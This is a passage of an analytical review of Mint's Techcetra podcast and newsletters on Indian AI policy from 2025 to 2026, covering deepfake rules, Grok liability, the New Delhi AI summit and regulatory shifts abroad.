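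D'Monte discussed the guidelines on 21 November 2025, in the first episode of Techcetra's new season. He and Das spent most of the episode on an internet outage, a leak of data on nearly 75 million people in India, and the country's data protection law. The notes describe the government's approach to AI as trying "to guide innovation without strangling it", which is close to the government's own description. They also describe the data protection law as "now officially in force". That was premature as a guide to what companies had to do, because most of the duties take effect only on 13 May 2027.

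### The year-end newsletter

Mint's newsletter issue *Inside the AI frenzy* (2025) looks back on 2025 mainly as a year of spending. Its lead essay covers chips, data centres and whether companies are getting their money back, but not AI law. The issue lists Rashmi Sanyal as editor and Tushar Deep Singh as producer but doesn't name the writer, who addresses readers in the first person and invites them to reply. D'Monte may have written it, but this is unconfirmed.

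The essay cites two studies with different findings on returns from AI spending and doesn't try to reconcile them. In a Wharton study, 75% of large US firms reported a return, while in an MIT study, 95% of organisations had seen no measurable return. Such figures can differ partly because a manager may count hours saved as a return, while an accountant waits for a change in profits. The essay also reports that 64% of organisations in India had not scaled up even half of their AI pilots.

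It is less careful elsewhere. It puts ChatGPT's users at "more than a million", although OpenAI had announced over 800 million weekly users that October. It also uses a trial in which AI tools slowed developers by 19% as evidence about AI in general, although the trial tested experienced programmers with tools from early 2025.

The essay reports that the IndiaAI Mission had secured 38,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models) for domestic firms at subsidised rates. A single Nvidia H100 can cost up to $40,000. If all 38,000 were H100s, which they are not, they would be worth about $1.5 billion. The essay also mentions a reported Nvidia investment of up to $100 billion in OpenAI alone. Subsidised access can help an Indian start-up train a modest model but not match the American laboratories, so the podcast's retreat from "dominance" looks sensible.

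### Grok and the deepfake rules

In January 2026 D'Monte and Das discussed Musk's chatbot Grok, which was in trouble in India, Malaysia and the EU over sexually explicit images. Voluntary principles could not settle the case. According to Mint's summary, the hosts debated whether the platform or the user should be responsible when AI-generated content is obscene.

Platforms' legal protection covers only what their users post. A social network that carries an obscene photograph is passing on somebody else's material, but when a user asks Grok for such a picture, the company's own model makes it. Musk's company also runs the network where the picture appears. If only the user were held responsible, the company would have little reason to change the model, while blaming the company alone would excuse someone who set out to humiliate a real person.

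Amendments to India's IT rules took effect on 20 February 2026. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* describes them as the country's first binding obligations specific to AI. They apply to platforms and other intermediaries and cover realistic synthetic audio, images and video, which platforms must label. Platforms have two hours to act on a person's complaint about intimate or impersonating images, and three hours, down from 36, to obey a takedown order from a court or the government.

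D'Monte and Das discussed the amendments four days before they took effect. The episode's title is a question about how enforceable such short deadlines are, and the notes describe them as the world's strictest. The hosts also considered whether a seven-day limit for resolving users' grievances would make platforms accountable. Their scepticism about enforcement was justified, because a large platform can't carefully investigate every complaint in two hours, so its safest course is to delete first. That helps the victim of a faked nude, but it also gives a politician a quick way to remove an embarrassing video that is real. The notes cover the practical difficulty for platforms but not the danger to genuine footage.

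The rules also cast some doubt on the podcast's claim, made seven weeks earlier, that India had avoided heavy regulation. MeitY had published draft labelling rules in October, and the December notes listed content labelling among the limits the government was setting. The hosts were therefore right to point to labelling, but they made it sound less strict than it turned out to be.

### New Delhi

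The same February episode previewed the India AI Impact Summit, which opened in New Delhi that day. The episode notes list Nvidia's Jensen Huang among the leaders attending, but he cancelled. *India's summit captures AI hubris and angst* (Bose and Dutta, 2026) reports that MeitY counted 500,000 visitors, 20 heads of government and delegates from 118 countries.

Mohit Pandey (2026), in *India AI Summit* for the trade newsletter AIM, reported registration delays and patchy internet on the first day. Visitors also could not pay by UPI, the instant payment system that India promotes abroad as a model of digital public infrastructure. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, apologised publicly. A university later had to leave the exhibition after a backlash for presenting a Chinese company's robot dog as its own.

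Officials extended the summit by a day, to Saturday 21 February, citing an "overwhelming response". Mint's newsletter criticised this in an issue titled *Ops need to match Optics*, which TelecomLive reposted. The issue opens by pointing out that exhibitors would start taking down their booths that Saturday afternoon and that leaders had booked their flights long before. It contrasts this with India's ambition to speak for the Global South on AI, offering open-source models and digital public infrastructure. The criticism is unsigned, so it can't be credited to D'Monte.

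What the governments and companies agreed to matters more than the embarrassing logistics. Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026) observed that the summit series, which began as a forum on AI safety, had become a place for governments to strike deals with AI companies, most of them American. OpenAI announced a partnership with the Tata Group, TCS's parent, and Nvidia announced work with Indian data-centre companies. The United States and Britain both endorsed the closing declaration, which they had not done in Paris. ORF America's *Impact, Development, and Deployment* reports that leading AI companies also made voluntary commitments, including one on testing how well models work in different languages and local contexts. This commitment is useful to India, but much easier for companies to accept than the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model.

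The products on show supported part of the podcast's account of Indian AI. Gnani.ai presented a five-billion-parameter model that processes speech without first converting it to text. It could run the telephone menus that D'Monte and Das had discussed in December, and could help people who don't read easily. Modi demonstrated smart glasses from Sarvam AI that translate speech in 12 Indian languages on the device, though smart glasses are unlikely to suit people without the latest devices. Sarvam also announced models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The larger one is small only compared with the trillion-parameter models mentioned in the podcast notes, so India was pursuing both small and fairly large models.

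The February 2025 worries about research and chips also proved reasonably well founded. Pandey reported that of a projected $200 billion in AI investment, about $17 billion was for deep technology and applications, and most of the rest was for infrastructure. Vaishnaw promised another 20,000 GPUs, and the new data centres would depend on Nvidia's chips. BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit* questioned what sovereignty could mean with 90% of the computing power elsewhere.

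BOOM also asked what would protect workers whose jobs disappear and citizens whom a faulty system deletes from official records. Bose and Dutta thought India had missed a chance to set the Global South's agenda on jobs. These criticisms are hard to answer with better logistics. Rajagopalan was more favourable in *India's AI Wedding Buffet*, finding Indian regulation "surprisingly light-touch and sensible" and worrying more about energy, semiconductors and taxes.

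### Later changes in Europe, America and India

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the EU AI Act as part of a package to simplify its digital rules. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring software would start as late as December 2027 instead of August 2026. The delay that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 gives the exporter in Pune more time to prepare its documents, but it still has to prepare them. Because the Indian government had waited, it also avoided copying a timetable that the EU later changed.

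In the United States, the debate shifted to whether the states or the federal government should regulate AI. In November 2025, CSIS's *Trump's Draft AI Preemption Order, EU AI Act Delays* discussed a draft order against state AI laws, and Trump signed a version the next month. The order relied on lawsuits and pressure over federal funding because it could not repeal state laws. In May 2026, Trump postponed another order, on AI and cybersecurity. CSIS's *Pope Leo Weighs in on AI and Trump Postpones Mythos-Inspired Executive Order* linked that order to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Nothing by D'Monte has been found on the EU AI Act delays or on proposals for an American regulator of frontier models.

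India moved in the other direction. The IT minister signalled in June 2026 that the country might need an AI law, and the subject then came up repeatedly in Parliament's monsoon session. The law was still only a proposal in August, when IAPP described the government as promoting AI on a large scale while facing basic legal questions about responsibility, safety, redress and the status of intermediaries. One of these questions, which D'Monte and Das had debated in relation to Grok, is whether the platform or the user is responsible for what the machine produces.
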